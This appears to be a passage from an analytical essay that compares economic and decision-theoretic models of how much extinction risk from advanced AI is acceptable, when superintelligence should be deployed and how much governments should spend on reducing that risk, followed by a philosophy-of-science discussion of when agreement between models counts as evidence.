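Ord admits that the result is in some ways obvious, because calling a life twice as good arguably means that one would accept a 50% chance of death to get it. He still finds it disconcerting that a technology would justify a 90% risk of extinction if it made life ten times better.

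### When the forecast matters after all

The break-even formula holds only under several conditions. The technology must multiply wellbeing by the same factor at all times, leave the population unchanged, and affect extinction risk only at the start. Extinction must have a value of zero, and the alternative must be never developing the technology.

The table shows the largest acceptable risk when some of these conditions fail. It assumes a constant population, constant wellbeing and an extinction risk of 0.2% a year without the technology.

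| Effect of the technology if humanity survives its arrival | No discounting | Discounting at 1% a year | Discounting at 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles wellbeing for ever | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doubles wellbeing for 100 years | 15% | 41% | 49% |
| Doubles wellbeing for ever, but also doubles later extinction risk | 0% | 42% | 47% |
| Doesn't change wellbeing, but cuts later extinction risk to a tenth | 90% | 15% | 6% |

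The discount rate affects every row except the top one. In the third row, someone who cares equally about all generations should refuse any risk, while someone who discounts at 3% should accept almost as much as in the top row. In the bottom row, the person who doesn't discount should accept by far the most. So people who disagree about discounting can get the same answer from the formula only if they believe that the technology would leave later risk roughly unchanged. That is hard to believe of advanced AI, which many people expect either to end the time of perils or to make it worse.

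Failure could also be worse than extinction. If it would be as bad as the future without the technology would be good, the break-even chance of survival becomes 2/(k + 1), where k is how many times better the technology would make life. When k is 10, the acceptable risk falls from 90% to 82%. If failure would be ten times as bad as this, the acceptable risk falls to 45%.

The last condition matters most in practice. Ord points out that people who worry about AI mostly want to develop it more slowly and carefully, and few want to give it up for ever. Suppose a technology would make life ten times better, and developing it carries a 20% risk of extinction this year or a 19% risk next year. Both risks are far below 90%, so we can't use the formula to choose between the two years. Developing it now is worth 8V. Waiting a year is worth more only if the discount rate and the background extinction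 rate total less than about 1.4% a year. The two people in the earlier example could agree that the technology is worth developing and still disagree about when.

### How much better could life become?

Even when the conditions hold, we still need k. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates what it could be if the benefit of AI is higher consumption. (The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.)

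In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g (10%) and carries a risk δ of extinction. He treats all the growth and risk as happening at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant. These assumptions satisfy Ord's conditions, so society only has to choose the number of years that maximizes sk.

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An extra year of AI lowers the chance of survival by a fraction δ and raises wellbeing by a fraction g/v. Society should therefore keep using AI until

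v = g/δ.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, AI is worth using until v reaches 10. v rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
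| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using the AI for any of these values of γ. Jones says that both values of δ are made up. When γ is 1, doubling δ, whose true value nobody knows, therefore changes the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to not using the AI at all.

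The model gives a firmer result when γ is above 1, because wellbeing then has an upper limit, however much people consume. With v at 6 today, k can't be more than 7/6 if γ is 2, or 13/12 if γ is 3. The largest acceptable risk is then one in seven (14%) or one in 13 (8%), even in exchange for unlimited wealth. We can use this bound without predicting how much growth AI will produce, but we need to be confident about γ and to believe that the benefits come only through consumption.

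Jones's richer model adds consumption growth of 2% a year without AI. It also adds the possibility that AI, as well as making people richer, may halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts the AI. These are the largest acceptable risks.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
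| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2, unlimited consumption justifies a risk of up to 7.1%, half the earlier limit of 14%, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit. The discount rate also matters again, because AI now improves the near future by a larger factor than the distant future. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1%.

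Longer lives change the answer much more than wealth does because the model puts a ceiling on the value of wealth but not on the value of extra years of life. They also reverse the effect of discounting. With half the death rate, the same cut in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster for ever. In a simpler case from Jones, the number of births each year is fixed and nobody discounts. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, and a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50%, as Ord's formula gives for k = 2. Someone who cares about the average wellbeing of the people alive at each time, rather than the total, would accept no risk. Ord's result holds on both views only if the technology leaves the population unchanged.

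*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds 2% growth without AI to the simplest model and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1, the best length of time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.9%. In August 2025 he corrected his calculation of the best length of pause, because the code had missed some cases in which pausing was better.

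### How long is it worth waiting?

Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, but says that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. Waiting is itself risky if the world is dangerous in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice.

Suppose humanity faces a background extinction hazard of λ a year until it deploys a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human. If the system is safe, it ends all other risks and humanity achieves its full potential; otherwise, humanity goes extinct. The only aim is to maximise the chance of achieving that potential, so the years before deployment have no value of their own.

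Let q(t) be the chance that a system deployed at time t is safe. The chance of success is then S(t)q(t), the chance of surviving until t multiplied by the chance that deployment goes well. A short wait raises q by a fraction q′/q per year and lowers S by a fraction λ. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

q′/q > λ,

and the best time to deploy is when the two sides are equal. (If safety research might speed up later, it could be right to wait past a time when they are equal.)

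We can bound the wait without knowing how fast safety research will progress. However good it is, q can't exceed 1, so waiting T years gives a chance of success of at most e^(−λT). Deploying now gives q. Waiting must therefore be worse if e^(−λT) is below q, which happens when T is greater than

ln(1/q)/λ.

If q is 50% now and λ is 0.1% a year, the bound is 693 years. The bound also holds if the background hazard varies, as long as λ is the lowest level the hazard ever reaches.

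The bound is true but loose. Suppose that deployment risk, p = 1 − q, falls continuously at a rate r of 10% a year. Then q′/q is rp/(1 − p), and the best time to deploy is when the risk has fallen to

p* = λ/(λ + r),

or about 1%. Starting from 50%, this takes about 39 years.

| Years of waiting | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 39 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 300 | 74% |
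| 693 | 50% |

Deploying too early is much worse here than deploying too late. Someone who waits 60 years too long loses about five percentage points, while someone who deploys immediately loses 45.

The best wait also depends much less on the background hazard than the bound does. If λ is 0.01% a year instead of 0.1%, the bound increases tenfold to about 6,900 years, but the best wait increases only from 39 years to 62. The speed of safety research matters more. If r is 1% and λ stays at 0.1%, the best wait is about 170 years.

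The bound fails if humanity could become safe without the technology, because λ would then fall to zero. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever. Someone who believed that figure and thought such a future would be as good as one with superintelligence should wait indefinitely rather than deploy a system with a 50% chance of being safe.

People may also disagree about which hazard to use. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, and cares only about that, would deploy the technology when its risk had fallen to 9%, although waiting until it fell to 1% would be best for humanity. Sharing a safety technique could raise total risk if it persuaded such a government to deploy before more careful developers could make the technology safer.

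### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom uses almost the same model to work out what would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations. His main point is that people alive now are not safe without superintelligence, since nearly all of them will die within decades. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the highest acceptable risk is about 97%. This is Ord's formula with k = 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years, k would be 1.5 and the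 highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The result only partly resembles Ord's, because most of the gain comes as extra years in the distant future. Discounting at 3% a year reduces the 40 years to about 18 and the 1,400 years to about 33, which lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure, the most striking in the paper, therefore depends on not discounting.

Bostrom then allows for safety progress. Let m₀ be today's death rate of 2.5% a year, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch, and r again the rate at which launch risk falls. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

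p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Since m₁ is tiny, this is close to λ/(λ + r), with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction rate. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19%, compared with about 1% in Binder's model. Most of the difference comes from replacing a 0.1% yearly chance that humanity dies out with a 2.5% yearly chance that any given person dies.

The table shows the best delay when the initial risk is 50%. Each row adds an assumption to the row above.

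| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety progress only | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| With 3% discounting | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Life also becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| With diminishing returns to extra life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |

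Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this with diminishing returns to added years of life, and takes the strength of the effect from studies in health economics.

### Which of these results are robust?

Bostrom concludes that long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor negligible. In all four versions, if safety work removes at least 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is never more than 18 years, even when the initial risk is 99%.

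When progress is slow, the versions disagree widely. If the initial risk is 99% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay ranges from 58 years to 825. If the initial risk is 50% and never falls, three versions favour launching immediately and the one with discounting but no improvement in the quality of life favours never launching. (The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also seems to contain a misprint. It gives a delay of 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, but the formula gives about 31.)

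Another robust result is that even an enormous benefit doesn't justify launching at any risk. However good life after superintelligence might be, the risk at which people should stop waiting can't exceed

(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where ρ is the discount rate. With 3% discounting and 10% safety progress, this is 34%. Once the benefit is large enough, making it larger hardly matters, and the best time to launch depends on the chance of living to receive it.

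The effect of discounting depends on what we assume superintelligence would do. If it only lengthens life, a higher discount rate favours waiting, because the gains are far away. If it also makes life much better, a higher rate favours launching sooner, because people are impatient for the improvement. So when waiting is an option, we may not know whether discounting favours waiting or launching, even though Ord's formula makes discounting look harmless in this kind of comparison.

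In a more detailed version, the speed of safety progress changes. Bostrom expects progress to be moderate before anyone can build the system, very fast for a short time once researchers can study the real thing, and then slower and slower. In his scenarios, safety work at first reduces risk by 70% a year, then 25%, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, but without diminishing returns, a 20% risk is worth reducing further while progress is 25% a year, because the threshold for launching is about 12%. Once progress slows to 5%, the threshold rises to about 37%, so launching is better than waiting.

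The best pause therefore often lasts between a few months and a few years, and it should come after the system exists. So he advises moving quickly towards the capability and then slowing down before full deployment. This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements.

Bostrom also adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. Under the best plan, developers then launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests help only if developers are willing to delay after a bad result.

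### Objections

Bostrom notes that his measure of risk could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. This exposes a weakness in the model, because a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Few people would accept either. Jones makes the same assumption for smaller risks, treating a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk in his model.

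The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people want more than a long and pleasant life for themselves. He expects that most would reject even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This argument doesn't address consent or concern for people who haven't been born.

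Other readers objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait and tests a case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system exists. The best pauses become only somewhat longer with 3% discounting, but some become much longer with 1.5%. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, so his main results assume it won't happen.

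He is also careful not to present the results as policy advice. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and an attempted pause could drive research into secret or military programmes, come too early to be useful, or become a permanent ban. Häggström thinks such disclaimers are a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that powerful people may take literally.

The most serious objection is that the model gives no weight to future generations. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse their interests too, but postponed this because the paper was already long. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse this restricted view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible one. He adds that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. In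 earlier work, he argued that very long delays can be justified if they make extinction less likely.

We can test how much the restriction matters by supposing that people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected remaining lifespan for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 50%, 10% safety progress and no discounting, they could wait about 19.6 years before launch instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. In this case, a modest concern for future generations changes the launch date more than discounting, a better quality of life or diminishing returns did.

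## Can a rough calculation show how much to spend on reducing risk?

A government that faces a dangerous technology can accept the risk, wait for it to fall, or pay to lower it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much the government should pay, first with a few lines of arithmetic and then with a full model, so we can check the rough answer against the detailed one.

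### The rough version

US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, this is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. The calculation counts only people alive today.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut back economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He gives the comparison little weight, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

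The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is the most that anyone who accepts the inputs should spend. It doesn't set a minimum, because the right amount to spend on something that doesn't work is zero. In later slides, Jones calls the calculation incomplete until we know how effective the spending would be.

He tries to find a minimum for spending by multiplying three cautious figures. He assumes that raising spending by 1% lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, that the risk is 1%, and that the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product, 0.01 × 1% × 180, is 1.8% of GDP. But the first figure depends on how much society already spends. In his full model it is zero when spending is zero, so by assuming that it is at least 0.01 at the best level of spending, he already assumes that some spending is worthwhile.

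### The full model

In the model, a planner chooses the share s of GDP to spend on safety each year for T years. At the end of that time, humanity faces the extinction risk once. She weighs the consumption people give up against the value of the rest of their lives. The risk is

δ = δ₀[(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)],

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending and φ is the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove. Of this removable part, one year's GDP would eliminate a fraction ξ. The exponent Ts is the total spending in years of GDP.

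In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending a whole year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money could bring it below 0.5%. The table gives some of Jones's results.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
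| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The risk is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also runs a Monte Carlo simulation that draws them at random 10 million times. δ₀ varies from 0 to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. If δ₀ can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% and only 13% of runs give zero.

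The runs that give zero mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. In the baseline, dividing ξ by five lowers the answer from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

### Checking the model against the ceiling

These results conflict with the ceiling. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk in the baseline is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, because that risk is 0.5% and a life that continues ten years from now is worth about 120 years of consumption today. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth about 40%. The planner therefore pays about four times what the extra safety is worth to her.

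The cause is a mismatch of units. The model counts income in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, which makes life ten times too valuable relative to income. The rough version avoids this, because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years over which people pay. (The 1.8% figure has the same problem, and falls to 0.18% a year if the period is ten years.)

When the units match, spending a year's GDP reduces risk by an amount worth only 30% of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Across the input ranges used in the Monte Carlo simulation, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of cases, compared with 67% in the published results, so the finding that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases no longer holds.

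Large spending can again be worthwhile if the estimated risk is higher. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once δ₀ is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer to one question in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year.

### How effective would spending have to be?

The corrected baseline doesn't show that the world already spends enough. The model assumes that the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth billion, whereas a real programme could begin with the cheapest opportunities. Few people have tried this. Worldwide spending on AI's existential risk was a little over $100 million in 2024, according to an estimate in *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column syndicated in DT Next. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the right amount but that it was "way bigger than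 anything we're spending now", which is a weaker claim than the 1% and easier to defend.

We can use the rough calculation to find how effective a programme must be. If each of about 340 million American lives is worth $7.5 million, the value Jones uses for a risk ten years away, together they are worth about $2,550 trillion. A programme that costs $100 billion therefore pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk by about 1 in 25,000. This threshold doesn't depend on the total risk, as long as the total risk is at least that large.

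Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a calculation of this kind for nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They put the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people at about 1.85% over a decade. They list measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over that decade, and claim these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about an eighteenth.

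Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the benefit at 7% a year as if it all came at the end of the decade. The benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of it goes to Americans alive today, and their share alone exceeds the cost.

The programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, and would fail the test at 0.05. The claim that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. Their own estimate is 0.5 points.

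They assume much more effective spending than Jones does. In his baseline, about $29 trillion (a year's US GDP) reduces risk by 0.25 percentage points, while they assume $400 billion reduces it by 0.1 points. Each dollar therefore removes nearly 30 times as much risk in their calculation, although part of the gap may arise because they include pandemics and nuclear war. This difference affects the result far more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $10 million, and neither side has measured how effective the spending would be.

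### Why leaving out future generations gives a lower bound

Someone who values future generations has more to lose from extinction than a selfish planner does. Jones's model adds those generations' welfare to the value of the planner's own future, which raises the benefit of every reduction in risk without changing its cost. The optimal amount for a selfish planner to spend is therefore a lower bound for anyone who thinks future lives are good on the whole. This argument doesn't depend on the units, but it would fail for someone who expected future lives to be so bad that losing them would be a gain.

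Jones tests a modest version in which the planner also cares about one future generation the size of the present population. Because its members would have whole lives ahead of them, he counts each as worth twice a living person, which triples the value at stake. In his figures, optimal spending rises from 15.8% of GDP a year to 29.5%. When the units match, it rises from zero to about 2.7%, so the selfish lower bound of zero was correct but didn't help this planner decide how much to spend.

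The amount worth spending can also fall if the spending barely reduces risk. If the value at stake triples, spending can be a third as effective and still be worthwhile, but spending that has no effect isn't worthwhile however much we care about the future. Other dangers also lower the amount worth spending, as they did in Thorstad's reworking of the biosecurity estimate. *The Paradox of Doom* presents this as a general problem, arguing that the higher people believe extinction risk to be, the more they discount the future and the less they will pay to protect it.

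Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving future generations out of the calculation. If the existence of future generations mattered overwhelmingly, governments should impose extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on what living people would pay could win support, and would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight.

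### What the discussants said

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that Jones's benchmarks describe how people value extinction. Official values of life are based on small risks to individuals, so Jones again has to treat extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

She compares this with what the United States pays for protection against asteroids. She guesses that spending about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This saves about 4,080 lives in expectation, at a cost of about $750,000 each, a tenth of the value Jones uses for a life. The comparison is much stronger evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought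 NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence.

Her other explanation for the low spending is free-riding between countries, which Shulman also raised against Aschenbrenner's model. The problem could be worse with AI. If the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries might speed up theirs to gain the economic benefits, which would undo some of the reduction in risk.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari (2025) praises Jones for attempting the question without good data, but finds the Covid comparison weak because the pandemic's deaths and costs were much better defined. He suggests another comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. He also doubts the surveys of AI researchers because the answers may reflect how the organisers framed the questions.

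His most important objection is that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, since most proposed safety measures also affect how fast AI advances. Gans goes further in *i think we will be ok*, which he wrote after hearing Jones's paper at a conference. He says the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. If so, much of the cost would be lost economic growth, which Jones's model leaves out.

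Lashkari adds that society will learn about the danger as AI develops, whereas Jones's planner makes one decision at the start. He also suggests that the planner might use the worst plausible probabilities rather than an average. This wouldn't necessarily raise spending, because the worst case might be one in which safety work doesn't help.

### A planner who would give up most of her consumption

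*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reaches the same qualitative conclusion as Jones, with larger estimates. Its planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a future in which AI takes over the economy. The economy then grows by perhaps 30% a year, unless the AI's goals turn out to be wrong and everyone dies. With 3% discounting and γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption permanently to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk fifty years later, she would give up at least 10% of consumption under every combination of growth and discount rates in the paper.

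The two papers agree in direction because in both, extinction destroys many years of life, and each year of life is worth several years of consumption. But Growiec and Prettner calculate only what removing the risk would be worth. Their figures, like the $100,000, are upper limits that don't account for how much risk the money would remove. Their conclusion that the world invests far too little in AI safety also needs evidence of how much spending would reduce the risk.

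They also ask how much immediate extinction risk the planner would accept in return for the faster growth. The middle column below gives the value of life that their published results imply.

| γ | A year of life today, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable extinction risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 45% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer values of γ above 1, but the values of life in the lower two rows are far higher than people's choices imply. In his earlier paper on AI, Jones valued a year of life at about six years of consumption. The difference comes from the level of consumption at which life is worth nothing, which Growiec and Prettner's results imply is about 1/47,000 of today's level, or roughly a dollar a year. Jones instead adjusts his formula for wellbeing to match the official value of a life, so raising γ doesn't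 inflate the value of life.

With γ at 1.5, valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the largest acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. The planner's near-total refusal to accept risk therefore comes mostly from the choice of zero point. With γ at 1, the same change only slightly lowers what she would pay each year to remove a 10% risk, from 87.5% of consumption to about 80%.

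## When is agreement between a simple and a richer model evidence?

Jones's model and the one by Growiec and Prettner use different equations, but both imply that society should give up a lot of consumption to reduce the risk from AI. Their agreement is not evidence about how much risk the spending would remove, because neither model contains a measurement of that. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about when agreement between models is evidence, mostly using examples from biology and economics.

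### Levins's robust theorems

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Levins (1966) writes that a faithful model of an ecosystem would need perhaps 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Computers of the time couldn't solve such equations, and nobody would understand the solution if they could. Levins preferred to give up precision. In his models, he often assumed only that one quantity increases with another, or that a curve bends upwards, and he predicted inequalities instead of exact values.

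Even these models contain false simplifications, and a result might come from those simplifications. Levins therefore studied each problem with several models that simplified it in different ways but shared a biological assumption. If the models gave similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, because it was less likely to depend on any one model's simplifications.

For example, three of Levins's models imply that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. The first has a few distinct environments, and the second has a continuous range of them. Both identify the population that would do best, but evolution might never produce that population, so Levins added a third model with explicit genes. It gave a similar result.

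He contrasts this with the claim that species with a higher natural growth rate have smaller average populations. Two quite different models imply this, but they agree because both happen to make an overcrowded population crash faster when its growth rate is high. Nobody meant to assume that, and it may not be true. In the simpler model, adding one term for deaths from other predators can reverse the result.

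### Can false models support a true conclusion?

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, object that agreement between models is not evidence. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is also true. But if every model is false, or if we don't know whether any is true, a shared implication could be false. Levins wanted a method for models that everyone knows to be false, so the objection applies to the cases he cared about.

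Levins (1993) replies in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that most models are partly true. A model has a core that we believe or want to test, and other parts that we add for convenience. Suppose the core implies the same result when we combine it with any one of several convenient assumptions. If those assumptions cover every possibility, the core implies the result by itself. If they cover only some, we can be more confident when they cover a wider range, but we don't have a proof.

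The two-sided bound on the value of a safety programme meets the stricter condition. Its core assumptions are that humanity must survive this century to enjoy later ones, that each century is worth v, and that the programme affects only this century's risk. The path of later risk varies. Someone who is sure that later risk will stay within a given range knows that the true path is one of those in the range, but not which one. Orzack and Sober accept the inference in that situation. Muñoz Morán's twenty scenarios are weaker evidence in this respect, because they use only four paths of risk and the true path is probably none of them.

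### What the models have in common

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains how to find the core. The modeller looks for a result that varied models share and works out which common structure produces it. The next steps are to interpret that structure as a claim about the world and investigate what would stop it from producing the result.

His main example is the simplest model of predators and prey. In this model, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

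rb/m,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio falls. If r and m are both 0.5 and the pesticide changes each by 0.1, there are a third fewer predators for each prey animal. This result, the Volterra principle, still holds if the modeller limits how many prey the environment can support, or how much a predator can eat. The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles for ever, but this prediction fails as soon as there is a limit on the number of prey. So the same simple model can give one robust result and one fragile result.

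According to Weisberg, a robust theorem always has the form "if the common structure is present and other things are equal, the result will follow." Applying it to a real field means showing that the structure is present there and that nothing interferes. Our confidence in the theorem comes from past experience of using such equations to describe populations, and agreement between models only helps us find it.

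Statisticians have used survival curves, which show how a given hazard adds up over time, extensively for patients, machines and fossil species. There is no such experience with models in which a planner chooses humanity's extinction risk, so agreement between two planner models is weaker evidence than agreement between two survival models.

Weisberg's method also shows what agreement between the extensions of the constant-risk model can't support. Thorstad and Muñoz Morán vary the path of risk, the growth of value and the length of protection, but they always assume that extinction ends all value. To test that assumption, let E be the value of whatever would follow human extinction, such as the lives of other animals or of another intelligent species. The value of a programme that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

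gain = f × r₁ × (U − E),

where r₁ is this century's risk and U is the value of the future if humanity survives the century. If E were half of U in every scenario, all twenty of Muñoz Morán's figures for one century's protection would be twice too high. If E were greater than U, they would all have the wrong sign. The models would still agree with one another, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

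Tarsney's model allows for another civilisation to replace humanity. Suppose humanity could last a billion years, but if it died out, another civilisation would take its place after a million years and do equally well until the same end date. Extinction would then destroy only a thousandth of the future's value. Allowing for replacement wouldn't change which of two programmes for reducing extinction risk is better, because it would lower the value of both by the same factor. But it could change whether either is better than spending the money on global health.

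### How independent are the lies?

*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism that the modeller wants to study. Galilean assumptions leave out other causes, as a physicist might leave out friction. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics possible. We learn something about the mechanism when a result depends on a substantial assumption, but a result that depends on a tractability assumption may be an artefact of the mathematics.

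Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model makes the substantial assumption that society can reduce the hazard by giving up consumption. It also uses the formula δ̄A^αx^β for the hazard, mostly for tractability, since nobody thinks that extinction risk follows an exact power law. The result about acceleration still holds when they replace this formula with a much wider class of functions, so it isn't an artefact of the formula, but this doesn't show that society can in fact reduce the hazard by giving up consumption.

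Kuorikoski and colleagues compare such checks with independent measurements. Suppose we are initially undecided about a claim, and two methods each give the right answer 80% of the time. If the first method supports the claim, we should be 80% confident that the claim is true. If both do and their errors are independent, we should be 94% confident. If the second method always makes the same errors as the first, we should still be 80% confident.

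Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, doubt that models are ever independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Modellers in the same field use the same techniques, so their false assumptions may be related. They also always leave some false assumptions unvaried. In one of the paper's examples, a modeller of forest change checked what happens if new trees don't replace dead ones immediately, but left other unrealistic assumptions alone. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, which someone must then confirm with data.

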